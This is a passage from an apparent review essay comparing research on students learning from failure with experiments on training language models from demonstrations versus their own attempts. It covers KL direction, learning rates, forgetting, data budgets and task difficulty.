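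Supporters of productive failure have a different explanation. Sinha and Kapur complain that researchers often test a version that lacks most of the design's features and then conclude that the design fails. In the Australian lesson, the teacher did discuss a common wrong method, but had prepared it in advance and didn't build on what the children had written. The children were also at the age at which Sinha and Kapur found no benefit. This defense and the explanation based on complexity share a weakness, because either side can usually find something in a study to blame after seeing a result it dislikes.

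Another difference between the studies may matter more. In the Australian experiments, only the children who had the lesson first could practice the correct method before the test, because the others had used their problem-solving time before the lesson. Kapur's students failed for two periods but solved three practice problems after the lesson. The Australian experiments therefore show that 15 minutes of practice after a lesson can help more than 15 minutes of failure before it, at least for young children and mostly for calculations. They don't show whether failing first would help students who also practice afterwards.

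### One's own failures and other people's

If students benefit from comparing wrong solutions with the right one, a teacher could save time by handing out wrong solutions instead of having students produce them. Kapur tested this with 136 eighth-grade students at two schools. Before the same lesson, some classes invented measures of consistency, while others studied and judged six solutions that earlier students had commonly produced. The students who had made their own attempts did better on understanding and transfer, and equally well on procedure. In his randomized experiment, students who studied others' failed attempts scored between those who made their own and those who were taught first.

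Research on memory also supports attempting first. Making an error usually helps people remember the right answer, provided they get corrective feedback (Metcalfe et al., 2024). *Learning from one's own errors and those of others* (Metcalfe and Xu, 2017) reports three experiments in which people who answered aloud, rightly or wrongly, later remembered the correct answer better than people who had listened to someone else's answers.

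Other experiments on problem solving had different results. In Hartmann, van Gog and Rummel's *Preparatory effects of problem solving versus studying examples prior to instruction* (2021), students attempted a problem, watched another student's whole failed attempt, or saw only the failed solutions before they all had the lesson. Those who watched the whole attempt gained more conceptual knowledge than those who tried the problem themselves and failed. They were also better able to use what they already knew, perhaps because watching left them more time to think. In *Productive versus vicarious failure* (2022), the same researchers found that watching and attempting prepared students equally well.

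Whether students could have made a mistake themselves may matter more than who made it. *Do examples of failure effectively prepare students for learning from subsequent instruction?* (Hartmann, van Gog and Rummel, 2020), an earlier experiment, found that failed solutions helped more when students saw the person who produced them as similar to themselves. But Kapur's students studied failures by students much like them and still learned less than students who made their own failed attempts, so the evidence is divided.

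Studying other people's errors helps students slightly on average. *A framework for learning from erroneous examples and meta-analysis of empirical research* (Alemdag, Eichelmann and Narciss, 2025) combined 177 effect sizes from 42 papers that compared erroneous examples with correct examples or problem solving. The average advantage of erroneous examples was g = 0.136, and it was larger when students got an explanation of the error or a prompt to explain it themselves. Because the meta-analysis mixes two comparison groups, it can't show whether students learn more from other people's errors or from their own. It does support the idea that an error is most useful when it comes with an explanation of what is wrong.

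### Two predictions for language models

The first prediction is that a model learns more from a demonstration after failed attempts than before them. To test this, researchers would train two copies of a model on the same questions and demonstrations, with the same number of attempts, and change only whether the attempts come before or after the demonstrations. The research on students suggests that any advantage for failing first should appear mainly on transfer questions, with little or none on questions like those in training.

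A student who fails remembers the attempt, but a model that only fails in ordinary reinforcement learning is unchanged, so a demonstration afterwards can teach it no more than it could have before. Attempts after the demonstration are more likely to succeed and so give the model something to learn from, much like the Australian children's practice after their lesson. A fair test of attempting first therefore has to let the failure affect the training, for example by placing the failed attempt in the text before the demonstration or having the teacher write the demonstration as a reply to it.

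The second prediction is that a model learns more from its own failures than from another model's. Suppose a model often forgets the second case of the equation with the absolute value of 2x − 5. If it sees its own answer of 7 next to a correction, the correction addresses a mistake it is likely to repeat. Another model's failed attempt may contain an algebra slip that this model would almost never make. To test the prediction, researchers would train two copies of the model on the same correct solutions and an equal number of failed attempts, using the model's own failures for one copy and another model's for the other. A third copy could learn from another model's attempts that contain the same mistakes as its own. If it did as well as the copy trained on its own failures, the benefit would come from which mistakes were shown, regardless of which model made them.

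## Whether the author of the data matters when all else is equal

A fifth view is that who wrote the training text matters less than the other four views suggest. In comparisons of SFT on demonstrations with RL on a model's own attempts, the two methods usually also differ in the loss, the learning rate (which sets how far each update moves the model's weights), the amount of text, and how often the model trains on each text. If these differences explain most of the results, developers could get much of the benefit of training on a model's own attempts by changing how they train on demonstrations.

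The differences in training settings can be large. In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a learning rate of 0.000001 for RL and ten times that for SFT. In their first comparison, RL also trained on eight attempts at each question, while SFT trained on a single solution. These settings are ordinary, but if the SFT model in such a comparison forgets more or generalizes less, nobody can tell which setting is responsible.

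### Changing one thing at a time

*On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar, 2026) separated these factors by using distillation, in which a teacher model can score any text, including the student's. Either the student or the teacher wrote the answers in each run. At every token, training compared the two models' probabilities for all possible next tokens, using forward or reverse KL and a learning rate of 0.00001 or 0.00005. Developers usually combine teacher-written text with forward KL and student-written text with reverse KL, so half of these eight combinations are unusual.

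In the main experiments, Llama models with 1 billion parameters learned from Llama teachers with 8 billion. A second set of experiments used Qwen models with 1.5 and 7 billion. The tasks were medical questions, science questions, and Countdown, in which the model must combine three given numbers to reach a target. The researchers first trained a separate teacher for each task, so that it had something to teach. They then ran every combination three times, for 150 updates each time.

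Averaged over the three tasks, the best Llama combination with own attempts reached 72% accuracy, and the best with teacher-written text reached 73%. The kind of KL mattered more. With forward KL, average accuracy stayed between 71% and 73%, whoever wrote the text and whichever learning rate the researchers used. With reverse KL, it ranged from 35% to 72%. The medical questions give an idea of how the factors combine:

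| Accuracy on medical questions (%) | Own attempts | Teacher-written text |
|---|---|---|
| Forward KL, lower learning rate | 67.0 | 68.2 |
| Forward KL, higher learning rate | 55.7 | 62.8 |
| Reverse KL, lower learning rate | 69.3 | 5.7 |
| Reverse KL, higher learning rate | 59.3 | 46.0 |

The 5.7% varied a lot between runs, and it rose to 27.0% when the teacher sampled its answers more randomly. Still, someone who had tried only reverse KL at the lower learning rate would have concluded that training on the student's own attempts works far better than training on the teacher's answers. With forward KL at the same rate, it hardly seems to matter who wrote the data.

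How much the models forgot depended on the learning rate. On seven benchmarks unrelated to the training tasks, the average score changed by at most 1.3 points at the lower rate and fell by 11.2 to 14.0 points at the higher one. When Piskorz and colleagues tried a finer range of learning rates on Countdown, the copies trained on teacher-written text forgot slightly less in nearly every comparison, contrary to the usual claim that they forget more. With forward KL, models trained at the lower rate were almost as accurate on the new task, so most of this forgetting was avoidable.

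These results are compatible with the earlier finding that a model forgets more the further it moves from its starting point. They suggest that how far the model moves depends more on the learning rate than on who wrote the text. At the lower rate, 85% to 90% of the weights stayed practically unchanged, compared with 52% to 60% at the higher rate.

On harder Countdown problems, with four numbers instead of three, models trained on their own attempts did score 10% to 15% higher than those trained on teacher-written text, with either kind of KL. This advantage did not reliably last. After 300 updates of RL on four-number problems, the best results came from models that had first learned from teacher-written text, even though they had solved almost none of these problems when RL began.

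Who wrote the data also affected style. In another experiment, the researchers instructed the teacher to reason in Spanish, and the students picked up Spanish in every combination except when they trained on their own attempts with reverse KL. The researchers' explanation is that the teacher still gives an English continuation a reasonable probability when the student has begun in English, and reverse KL doesn't require the student to cover the Spanish alternatives.

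All of these answers were short, with the teachers' averaging 94 to 135 tokens. In a mathematics test where solutions averaged 622 tokens, training on the student's own attempts with reverse KL did best, raising accuracy from 53.1% to 59.0%. That would fit the argument that the mistakes of a student trained to copy compound over long solutions. However, the researchers ran each combination only once and reported its best score during training, which favors runs whose scores fluctuate.

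### Why forward KL tolerates any text

A language model computes a raw score for every possible next token and then converts the scores into probabilities. The two kinds of KL push on a token's score by different amounts. If s(v) and t(v) are the student's and teacher's probabilities for token v, and D is the reverse KL at that point in the text, the pushes are

forward: s(v) − t(v)

reverse: s(v) · ( log( s(v) / t(v) ) − D ).

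A positive value lowers the token's score and a negative value raises it.

Suppose the student has just written "x = 7" in the equation with the absolute value of 2x − 5, and there are only two possible next tokens. One is "or", which opens the second case, and the other ends the solution. The teacher gives "or" a probability of 90% and the student gives it 1%. Forward KL pushes "or" up by 0.89, but reverse KL pushes it up by only 0.07, because its formula multiplies the push by the student's small probability. Reverse KL therefore does little to teach a student something it almost never does.

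Reverse KL has the opposite problem with tokens that the student uses and the teacher avoids. If the student gives a token a probability of 20% and the teacher gives it one in a million, forward KL pushes the token down by 0.2 and reverse KL by 2.0. If the teacher gives it one in a trillion, the forward push is still 0.2, but the reverse push is 4.2. The reverse push has no upper limit, so a few tokens can dominate an update. Developers usually cap the size of each update to prevent this. When Piskorz and colleagues removed the cap, reverse KL did much worse, while forward KL remained effective.

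The push from forward KL always lies between −1 and 1, so a small change in who writes the text can change the update only slightly. The researchers prove a bound of this kind, and also that no such general bound exists for reverse KL. Reverse KL teaches mainly by discouraging what the student does and the teacher wouldn't, which is most useful on text that contains the student's own mistakes.

The researchers also had the student and teacher write text jointly, in varying proportions, and even exaggerated the differences between them. On Countdown, forward KL kept accuracy above 80% throughout. It worked even when the student's own attempts became largely incoherent early in training. The teacher's feedback was at first useful only near the beginning of each of these attempts, but the useful part grew longer as the beginnings improved.

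In practice, who wrote the text often determines whether training uses forward or reverse KL. When training uses only the tokens that appear in the text, tokens sampled from the teacher give a natural estimate of forward KL, and tokens sampled from the student give a natural estimate of reverse KL. Simple comparisons of teacher-written text with the student's own attempts therefore tend to change both the author and the kind of KL.

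*Understanding Off- vs On-Policy Distillation* (Di, Li and colleagues, 2026) works out the target that each of the usual pairings of data and loss sets for a student with several teachers. Training on teacher-written text with forward KL moves the student toward an average of the teachers' probabilities. Training on the student's own attempts with reverse KL moves it toward a geometric mean, found by multiplying the probabilities together, taking a root and rescaling. The theory also applies to forgetting, because the student's starting version can count as one of the teachers.

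Suppose three teachers are choosing between two answers. An expert assigns the right answer a probability of 99%, and the other two assign it 50%. The average is 66% and the geometric mean is 82%, so reverse KL preserves more of the expert's knowledge. But if one of the undecided teachers assigns the right answer a probability of one in a million, the average falls to 50% and the geometric mean to 4%. Di and colleagues suggest that this helps explain why on-policy distillation can both retain old skills well and fail badly. In the experiments by Piskorz and colleagues, any such benefit for old skills was small compared with the effect of the learning rate.

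### What an equal budget means

An equal budget can mean more things for language models than for students. Hou and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B by RL on about 17,000 mathematics questions, with eight attempts at each. They then trained other copies by SFT and matched the amount of data to RL in four ways:

| What is equal | SFT examples | What remains unequal |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | about 15,000 | RL has eight attempts per question, SFT has one solution |
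| Questions that RL solved at least once | about 10,000 | RL often has several correct attempts per question |
| Correct attempts | 39,623 | RL also learns from wrong attempts |
| All attempts | about 138,000 | RL makes wrong attempts less likely, SFT makes them more likely |

Compute is a fifth possibility. If both methods train on 138,000 texts, the updates take about the same compute, but writing the texts may take different amounts. RL needs new attempts throughout training, whereas developers can reuse a set of demonstrations. But correct solutions to hard questions can take a lot of compute to produce. To get one per question, Hou and colleagues let a model try up to 128 times.

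They tested the models on twelve benchmarks outside mathematics, on subjects such as science, planning and reasoning in other languages. RL raised the average score from 33.8 to 43.8. The SFT scores depended on both the amount of data and its author. One source was Qwen3-14B, a stronger model, and the other was the copy of Qwen2.5-7B that RL had already trained:

| Source of the SFT solutions | One solution per question | All attempts matched |
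|---|---|---|
| Stronger model only | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| 90% stronger model, 10% RL-trained copy | 36.7 | 41.3 |
| Half and half | 35.4 | 42.9 |
| 10% stronger model, 90% RL-trained copy | 38.7 | 44.4 |
| RL-trained copy only | 38.7 | 43.7 |

With one solution per question, SFT generalized much worse than RL, consistent with the well-known claim. With all attempts matched, SFT on the RL-trained copy's text did about as well as RL, and adding 10% from the stronger model put it 0.6 points ahead. That lead could be due to chance, because each score has a standard error of about 0.4 and each model was trained only once. In a repeat with Qwen3-8B, the best mixture was half and half and scored 42.6, compared with 42.5 for RL. The safer conclusion is that SFT with enough suitable data can match RL.

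About 98,600 of the 138,000 examples had wrong answers, yet including them helped. Hou and colleagues suggest that wrong attempts often contain correct steps. The variety of methods also seems to matter. The researchers had another model label the solutions by method, and it found 138 methods, from modular arithmetic to proof by contradiction. Larger training sets included more rare methods, and models trained on these sets used those methods more often on other benchmarks. When the researchers left rare methods out of the training data, correct answers that used a rare method fell from 108 to 40 on one benchmark.

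Extra computation alone did not have the same effect. Three passes through the 39,623 correct solutions took nearly as much computation as one pass through all 138,000 attempts but led to lower scores outside mathematics.

These results show that the SFT loss alone does not prevent a model from generalizing. The best solutions came from a copy of the same base model that had already been trained with RL, so the results are not a reason to do without a model's own attempts. With the same loss and the same number of examples, changing who wrote the examples changed the score by 7.0 points (43.7 against 36.7), and by 2.4 points with Qwen3-8B.

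Part of this difference may come from the format of the answers. In the comparison with one solution per question, the copy trained on the stronger model's text scored 1.1% on MMLU-Pro, a test with up to ten options per question. Random guessing would get about 10%, so the copy was probably giving answers that the grader couldn't read. MMLU-Pro and a variant of it account for 6.3 of the 8.9 points by which this copy trailed RL. The copies trained on larger sets may have had the same problem.

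### Own attempts that are no longer fresh

In on-policy distillation, the student learns from text that is both its own and fresh, meaning that the student wrote it in its current state. Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2026) separated these two properties in *When Do We Need On-Policy Distillation?* by having the student write all its attempts before training and having the teacher score them once. During training, they recalculated only the student's probabilities, so the feedback still changed as the student improved.

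They compared stored and fresh attempts for 17 pairs of teachers and students, with up to 235 billion parameters. Stored attempts did better in 14 pairs when averaged over training, though by less than one point in four of them. Using stored attempts also made training up to 11.4 times faster, because the student didn't have to keep generating new attempts and the teacher didn't have to keep scoring them.

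In one pair, a 4-billion-parameter student started at 18.3% on a set of mathematics competitions. It reached 44.9% with fresh attempts of up to 16,384 tokens and 57.4% with stored ones. When both methods were limited to 4,096 tokens, stored attempts finished only 4.2 points ahead, so the length of the fresh attempts seems to explain much of the gap. During on-policy distillation, students can start to write longer and longer answers, correcting themselves repeatedly without progress. The teacher's scores then become less useful because the text is unlike anything it would write.

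The advantage of stored attempts was greater when the two models were less alike at the start. Zhao and colleagues compared each model's 64 most likely next tokens and found that the share in common correlated at −0.73 with the gain from stored attempts. For a pair with 89% in common, stored and fresh attempts both ended at 74.1%. Most of the pairs with little in common had Qwen3 students, while most of the others had students distilled from DeepSeek-R1, so other differences between the model families could have contributed.

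The author still mattered, because students did worse when Zhao and colleagues replaced the stored attempts with a fixed set of teacher-written solutions. But they used reverse KL, which also favored students' own attempts in the experiments by Piskorz and colleagues, so the result might have been different with forward KL. Stored attempts also failed when the student was a base model whose first attempts were too poor to learn from. Fresh attempts worked better for that model, presumably because they improve as the student does.

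RL can use old attempts as well. In *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL*, Ritter, Oertell and colleagues (2026) give each attempt y a fixed target, so that it doesn't matter if the model has changed since writing it. Training tries to satisfy

β · log( p(y) / p_old(y) ) = R(y) − V,

where p is the current model's probability for the attempt, p_old is its probability when the model wrote it, R is the reward, and β controls how strongly rewards change the model. V is a baseline calculated from the group's rewards, β times the logarithm of the average of exp(R/β).

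For the group of eight attempts at the absolute-value equation, two of them correct, β = 1 gives V ≈ 0.36. The target for a correct attempt is 1 − 0.36 = 0.64, so training tries to make it about 1.9 times as likely as when the model wrote it. Training tries to make a wrong attempt 0.7 times as likely. Once an attempt reaches its target, the model learns nothing more from it, whereas GRPO has no such stopping point.

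With a 4-billion-parameter model, this method beat GRPO on three sets of mathematics competitions, although it refreshed the model that wrote the attempts only every 50 updates. GRPO's attempts were at most one update old. In programming, Ritter and colleagues used a lag of about 400 updates and matched DeepCoder, which was trained with a version of GRPO, using about 200,000 attempts instead of 650,000. These results show that RL can work well without fresh attempts, but not that old attempts are better, because the two methods also use different losses. All of the old attempts still came from earlier versions of the same model.

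### Seeing the same solution many times

Differences in repetition can also look like an effect of who wrote the data. Some SFT recipes make 5 to 15 passes over a set of at most a thousand solutions. RL also repeats questions, but the model writes a new attempt each time.

Sheikh (2026), in *Fine Until Fine-Tuned*, kept the author the same and varied the repetition. He trained copies of a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model on its own correct solutions to mathematics problems. One copy saw 579 solutions about eight times each, and another saw 4,480 solutions once. A third worked on the same 579 problems as the first but got a different correct solution at every visit. All three had the same number of updates. Sheikh then trained them on something other than mathematics:

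| Accuracy on mathematics problems (%) | Before the later training | After ordinary instruction tuning | After harsher instruction tuning | After training on bare answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 579 solutions, about eight times each | 95.4 | 86.0 | 59.3 | 22.5 |
| 4,480 solutions, once each | 94.6 | 94.8 | 94.7 | 94.8 |
| New solutions to the same 579 problems | 94.6 | 95.0 | 94.9 | 94.2 |

The usual test at the end of the first training stage would not have shown the difference. The third copy had just as few problems as the first, which shows that the repeated text was the cause. With solutions from a stronger model, the copy trained on repeated text also fell, to 33.7% and 1.1% in the two harsher tests. In the harsher instruction tuning, the drop was 13 to 61 points larger than the comparison copy's, depending on the run.

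The copy had kept its ability to reason. Five updates on new mathematics solutions closed 98% of the gap that the harsher instruction tuning had caused. Twenty updates on reasoning about other subjects, with almost no mathematics, worked just as well. In a gentler version of the later training, mixing in 6.25% of the original solutions prevented the damage. The practical risk is that someone adapts a released model to a new task without taking either precaution.

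This could make SFT on a few demonstrations look more fragile than RL for a reason unrelated to who wrote them. Sheikh did not test RL, but his third copy, like a model trained with RL, got new text for old problems. Developers could get the same protection with demonstrations by collecting several solutions to each problem.

### A teacher that gets the problems wrong

Correctness seems to matter surprisingly little in on-policy distillation, although it is usually the first thing developers check in a demonstration. In *Distilling the Shape of Uncertainty*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026) compared two kinds of teacher for each of two students. One teacher had been through extra RL, and the other was a larger model trained in much the same way as the student. They then collected 7,000 problems that both teachers solved and 7,000 that both got wrong, and ran distillation on each set.

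| Student and teacher | Gain on problems the teachers solved (points) | Gain on problems the teachers got wrong (points) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek student, teacher with extra RL | +4.4 | +6.1 |
| DeepSeek student, larger teacher trained like the student | −0.6 | 0.0 |
| Qwen student, teacher with extra RL | +13.4 | +13.7 |
| Qwen student, larger teacher trained like the student | +0.2 | +1.2 |

The gains are averages across six mathematics tests. The teachers with extra RL helped just as much on problems they got wrong as on problems they got right, while the other teachers hardly helped even on problems they solved. Comparisons with human tutoring would not predict this. For instance, experiments on worked examples found smaller benefits when the examples included incorrect solutions.

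A partial explanation is that the teacher only scores the student's steps, and it may recognize a sensible step in a problem it cannot solve. Yang and colleagues also labeled each problem from one attempt by each teacher, so the teachers could probably have solved some of the problems labeled wrong on another try.

Yang and colleagues propose that the student mainly learns at which points in a solution to spread its probability over several possible next tokens. A good model does this at only a few points and is nearly certain of the next token at the rest. In the successful runs, the student's pattern of certainty and uncertainty became more like the teacher's. To test whether this was a cause of the improvement, the researchers gave one teacher the pattern of a more successful one, without changing which tokens it rated most likely. This change alone was enough to improve the student.

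If they are right, two sources of data with the same share of correct answers aren't necessarily equally good. But the result concerns a teacher's token-by-token judgments, so it provides little evidence about demonstrations that the teacher writes in full. SFT on a wrong solution still teaches the student its wrong steps, although Hou and colleagues found that many such solutions can help on balance.

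### What small models can settle

One good counterexample refutes a general claim, even if it comes from a model with a billion parameters. It is wrong to claim that training on a model's own attempts always causes less forgetting, or that a model can only memorize under SFT. But the small studies can't show how often these claims hold for the models that developers care about most.

Piskorz and colleagues used students of at most 1.5 billion parameters and solutions of at most 2,000 tokens. Current models often work on a task for far longer. If mistakes compound when a student learns by copying, learning from its own attempts becomes more valuable as solutions get longer. But a teacher's feedback on those attempts could become less useful, as Zhao and colleagues found when students' attempts grew long. This second effect also appeared in a student with 14 billion parameters, for which stored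 attempts beat fresh ones by several points.

The distillation experiments also gave every student a teacher that scored each token. They are therefore better evidence about who should write the text than about RL, and they do not show whether developers could do without a better teacher. These studies also did not look closely at students that almost never succeed, for which the case for demonstrations is strongest.

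The budget is the most immediate problem for the prediction that demonstrations lose their advantage as pass rates rise. In the experiments by Hou and colleagues, SFT on the RL-trained copy's solutions was 5.1 points behind RL when the number of questions was equal and 0.1 behind when the number of attempts was equal. The starting model and its pass rates were the same in both comparisons. A crossover observed at one pass rate could therefore appear at a different one, or not at all, if an equal budget were defined differently.

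## Whether the better source changes with difficulty and with the model's skill

If expertise reversal carries over to language models, demonstrations should lose their advantage over a model's own attempts as the pass rate rises, whether because the questions get easier or because the model gets better. Experiments in mathematics mostly support this prediction when only the questions change, but much of the evidence contradicts it when the model changes.

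### One model on easier and harder questions

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning What Reinforcement Learning Can't*, trained two copies of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model with extra pretraining in mathematics, for 120 steps on the same 8,000 questions. One copy learned by RL and the other by SFT on solutions written by DeepSeek-R1. To measure difficulty, they had the original model try 1,000 other questions eight times each. They called a question easy if the model got it right at least six times, medium if three to five times, hard if once or twice, and hardest if never.

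RL did better on the easy and medium questions, and SFT did better on the hardest. The RL copy improved at every level. The SFT copy solved more of the hardest questions than the model had before training, but it failed some easy and medium questions that the model had solved. Its answers also became longer at every level, even on questions that didn't need long answers.

The lost questions may have little to do with who wrote the solutions. Ma and colleagues used a learning rate fifty times higher for SFT (0.00005) than for RL (0.000001), and Piskorz and colleagues found in distillation experiments that forgetting depended mainly on the learning rate. The difficulty levels are also rough. The model has a 43% chance of failing eight times in a row on a question it solves 10% of the time, so some questions labeled "hardest" were ones it could sometimes solve. But this error affects both copies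 equally and can't explain why they differed.

A more important limitation is that Ma and colleagues sorted only the test questions by difficulty and trained both copies on questions of all levels. The results therefore show where each method's gains appear, but not which questions a developer should use for each method.

The second half of the study comes closer to answering that. In a method called ReLIFT, the model trains by RL, and whenever it fails all eight attempts at a question, the program sets aside a demonstration for that question. Once there are enough demonstrations to fill a batch, the model does one step of SFT on them.

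| Training of Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Average on six benchmarks (%) | Demonstrations used |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.4 | 0 |
| RL | 46.9 | 0 |
| SFT | 49.0 | 46,000 |
| SFT, then RL | 50.8 | 8,640 |
| ReLIFT | 52.6 | 8,640 |
| ReLIFT with demonstrations for other questions | 45.5 | not reported |

In the last row, the demonstrations were for randomly chosen questions that the model could sometimes solve, and the result was worse than RL alone. Demonstrations therefore seem to have helped on questions the model never solved and done harm on those it sometimes solved. However, the cutoff does not have to be exactly zero correct attempts. In shorter runs, ReLIFT did just as well when it also used demonstrations for questions with one or two correct attempts, provided that larger batches made the SFT steps less frequent. *Towards a Unified View of Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025), which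 also switches between RL and SFT question by question, found that more SFT was not always better and that the best cutoff depended on the base model and the data.

### Later results on difficulty

Later studies support parts of this result, but none fully replicates it. *How LLMs Fail and Generalize in RTL Coding for Hardware Design?* (2026) sorted 156 chip-design coding problems by the model's pass rate before RL. Pass rates rose most on problems that started below 20% and hardly changed on the easy ones, partly because those had little room to improve. The model never solved ten of the problems, before or after training. RL can thus raise low pass rates substantially, as long as the model sometimes succeeds. The study did not train a copy of the model with SFT for comparison.

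In *DeReason*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) recommend SFT on easy questions and RL on hard ones, the opposite of ReLIFT. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on questions from many subjects, using demonstrations from another model with 4 billion parameters. On four benchmarks, RL alone averaged 37.6% and SFT alone 41.8%. After SFT on the easy questions, the model averaged 43.8% with RL on the hard questions and 41.4% with SFT on them.

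This contradicts ReLIFT less than it seems to. In DeReason, a language model rated each question's difficulty from 1 to 5, based on things like the number of reasoning steps. A question with a high rating can still have a pass rate of 30%, especially after a round of SFT. The ratings also varied with the subject. Mathematics made up about 78% of the questions rated 4 and 96% of those rated 5, while the easier questions included many on history, biology and business. Hu and colleagues argue that demonstrations are an efficient way to pass on facts, which a model can't find by trial and error.

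Their results on individual benchmarks fit this explanation. SFT beat RL by 5.8 points on MMLU-Pro, where the base model scored 51.6%, but by only 1.3 points on a set of reasoning puzzles, where the base model scored 8.1%. If the prediction about pass rates were right, SFT's advantage would have been larger on the puzzles.

The point at which RL catches up may also vary widely between tasks. In *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), the base model scored an average of 0.31 out of 1 on the harder tasks. SFT raised this to 0.83, while 60 steps of RL raised it only to 0.33. If the score were a pass rate, about 95% of groups of eight attempts would have contained a success, so a lack of successes would not explain RL's small gain. However, the score may include partial credit, and 60 steps is a short run. Adding RL after SFT raised the score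 on the same tasks by 0.002, which could have been due to chance.

### Three models with the same data

Ma and colleagues also trained two weaker models, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, on the same questions and demonstrations. They don't discuss how the advantage of SFT over RL changes from model to model, but their scores are enough to calculate it. In this table, a positive number means that SFT did better, and the number in brackets is the model's score before training:

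| Mathematics test | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | +4.5 (1.3) | +5.6 (2.4) | +8.0 (6.9) |
| AIME 2024 | +2.9 (2.8) | +0.2 (6.2) | +5.8 (16.4) |
| OlympiadBench | −3.4 (18.5) | +2.1 (26.5) | +4.0 (29.7) |
| AMC | −3.2 (19.5) | −0.6 (31.1) | −2.3 (45.5) |
| MATH-500 | −2.4 (45.4) | +0.8 (63.8) | −0.9 (65.1) |
| Average | −0.3 (17.5) | +1.6 (26.0) | +2.9 (32.7) |

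For each model, SFT tends to have the advantage on the harder tests and lose it on the easier ones, as expertise reversal would predict. But on all five tests, SFT's advantage is greater for the strongest model than for the weakest. It should be smaller if greater skill has the same effect as easier questions.

The table also allows a rough version of the test proposed earlier, comparing a weaker model on easier questions with a stronger model on harder ones. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B starts at 18.5% on OlympiadBench, where RL beats SFT by 3.4 points. Qwen2.5-Math-7B starts at a similar 16.4% on AIME 2024, but there SFT beats RL by 5.8 points, so the starting pass rate cannot be all that matters. Another pair, with starting scores of 45.4% and 45.5%, gives almost identical results (−2.4 and −2.3).

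These numbers are suggestive at best. Each AIME has only 30 questions, so 5.8 points is less than two questions. The models differ in size and pretraining as well as skill. Perhaps the biggest problem is that answers were limited to 8,192 tokens. After SFT, the smallest model had learned to write answers as long as DeepSeek-R1's. Its answers on AIME 2024 averaged 7,925 tokens, so the limit probably cut many of them off.

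### When elaborate demonstrations are too much

Li, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, found a similar pattern when they compared different kinds of demonstrations. They trained ten models by SFT on solutions to problems from a set of 7,500. In one comparison, the solutions were either short or long, where the long ones included more checking and reconsidering. In another, the teacher had either 3 or 72 billion parameters. The scores are averages over five mathematics tests:

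| Student | Short traces | Long traces | Long minus short | Large teacher minus small teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 19.5 | 14.8 | −4.7 | −3.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 34.2 | 27.0 | −7.1 | −0.8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 43.4 | 40.3 | −3.1 | +0.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 47.2 | 48.9 | +1.7 | +6.6 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 54.3 | 59.2 | +4.9 | +3.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 59.3 | 73.0 | +13.7 | +6.5 |

Four Llama models showed the same trend, as long traces lowered the smallest model's score by 3.7 points and raised the largest model's by 3.8. Specialization also mattered, since a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model lost much less from long traces than a general model of the same size. Li and colleagues therefore suspect that small models often lack the necessary knowledge of the subject. They also trained the largest students with a different method and a higher learning rate, which may have contributed to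 the 32-billion-parameter model's large gain.

Li and colleagues compared one kind of demonstration with another and trained no model on its own attempts, so their results limit the prediction without refuting it. Demonstrations can still be the better source for a weak model, provided that the model can follow them. The weakest learners benefited least from the most elaborate help, which looks like the reverse of expertise reversal, but badly designed worked examples can overload beginning students too. The short traces are closer to the examples that beginners get in worked-example experiments than the long traces, which are full of second thoughts, and the weak models did better with the short ones.

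Small models may still benefit from some long traces. The 3B model averaged 45.9% with a mixture of one long trace to four short ones, higher than with either kind alone.

### A second look at the capacity gap

Researchers call the difficulty of learning from a much stronger teacher the capacity gap. In *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective*, Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase (2026) repeated the Qwen experiments by Li and colleagues and added the missing scores from before the students trained on the demonstrations. In most cases, the students were better at mathematics before this training. The table above therefore mostly compares how much the different demonstrations hurt the students' performance. The students' developers had already post-trained them, and the new solutions may have been no better than the data used there.

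Kajitsuka and colleagues then looked for tasks on which students still had something to learn. They chose 15 sets of reasoning puzzles on which the teachers, on average, beat the students by more than 30 percentage points. For each teacher, they also kept every problem it had solved. Li and colleagues had kept only problems that both teachers solved, which removed the hard problems that only the stronger teacher could solve.

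Demonstrations usually helped. When teachers of different sizes were compared, demonstrations clearly improved the students on 11 sets, and 8 of these showed signs of a capacity gap, meaning that the smallest students learned more from the weaker teacher. When long and short traces were compared, only 2 of 10 sets showed signs of a gap. When one teacher was far better at the task, its students did at least as well as the other teacher's students at every size. Most results come from single runs on small tests, so the overall pattern matters more than the exact counts. The capacity gap exists, but a teacher that can solve many more problems often makes up for it, mainly by supplying more correct solutions.

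Difficulty and the choice of teacher may also interact. In *Curriculum Learning-Guided Progressive Distillation in Large Language Models*, Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) trained a 0.5B-parameter student on either the easiest or the hardest fifth of a set of school mathematics problems. On the easy problems, the 3B teacher produced the best student (44.0%, compared with 43.2% for the 7B teacher). On the hard ones, the 7B teacher was slightly ahead (42.4% against 42.0%). With all three teachers, the student learned more from demonstrations on easy problems than on hard ones. These differences are small, but they suggest that a question the model fails is not necessarily a good one to demonstrate. A weak enough model may not learn much on the hardest questions from either demonstrations or its own attempts.

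### Readiness that the pass rate misses

The clearest case of a model no longer needing demonstrations comes from on-policy distillation. In *Learning Dynamics of On-Policy Distillation*, Hong, Motwani and colleagues (2026) trained two 1.5-billion-parameter students with the same teacher. The student that had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's long reasoning traces improved. The other, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, started without that training and became much worse at mathematics within 100 updates, even though its token probabilities moved closer to the teacher's.

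The researchers traced how this happened. The teacher gave low scores when the unprepared student answered early, so the student learned to keep reasoning. At a fixed set of points where it could either answer or continue, its probability of answering fell from 74% to 7%, compared with 30% for the teacher. But it couldn't use the extra reasoning. By the end, it reached the right answer only 8% of the time when it continued, while the teacher, continuing from the same text, did so 60% of the time. As the student's text became less coherent, the teacher's scores also became less informative.

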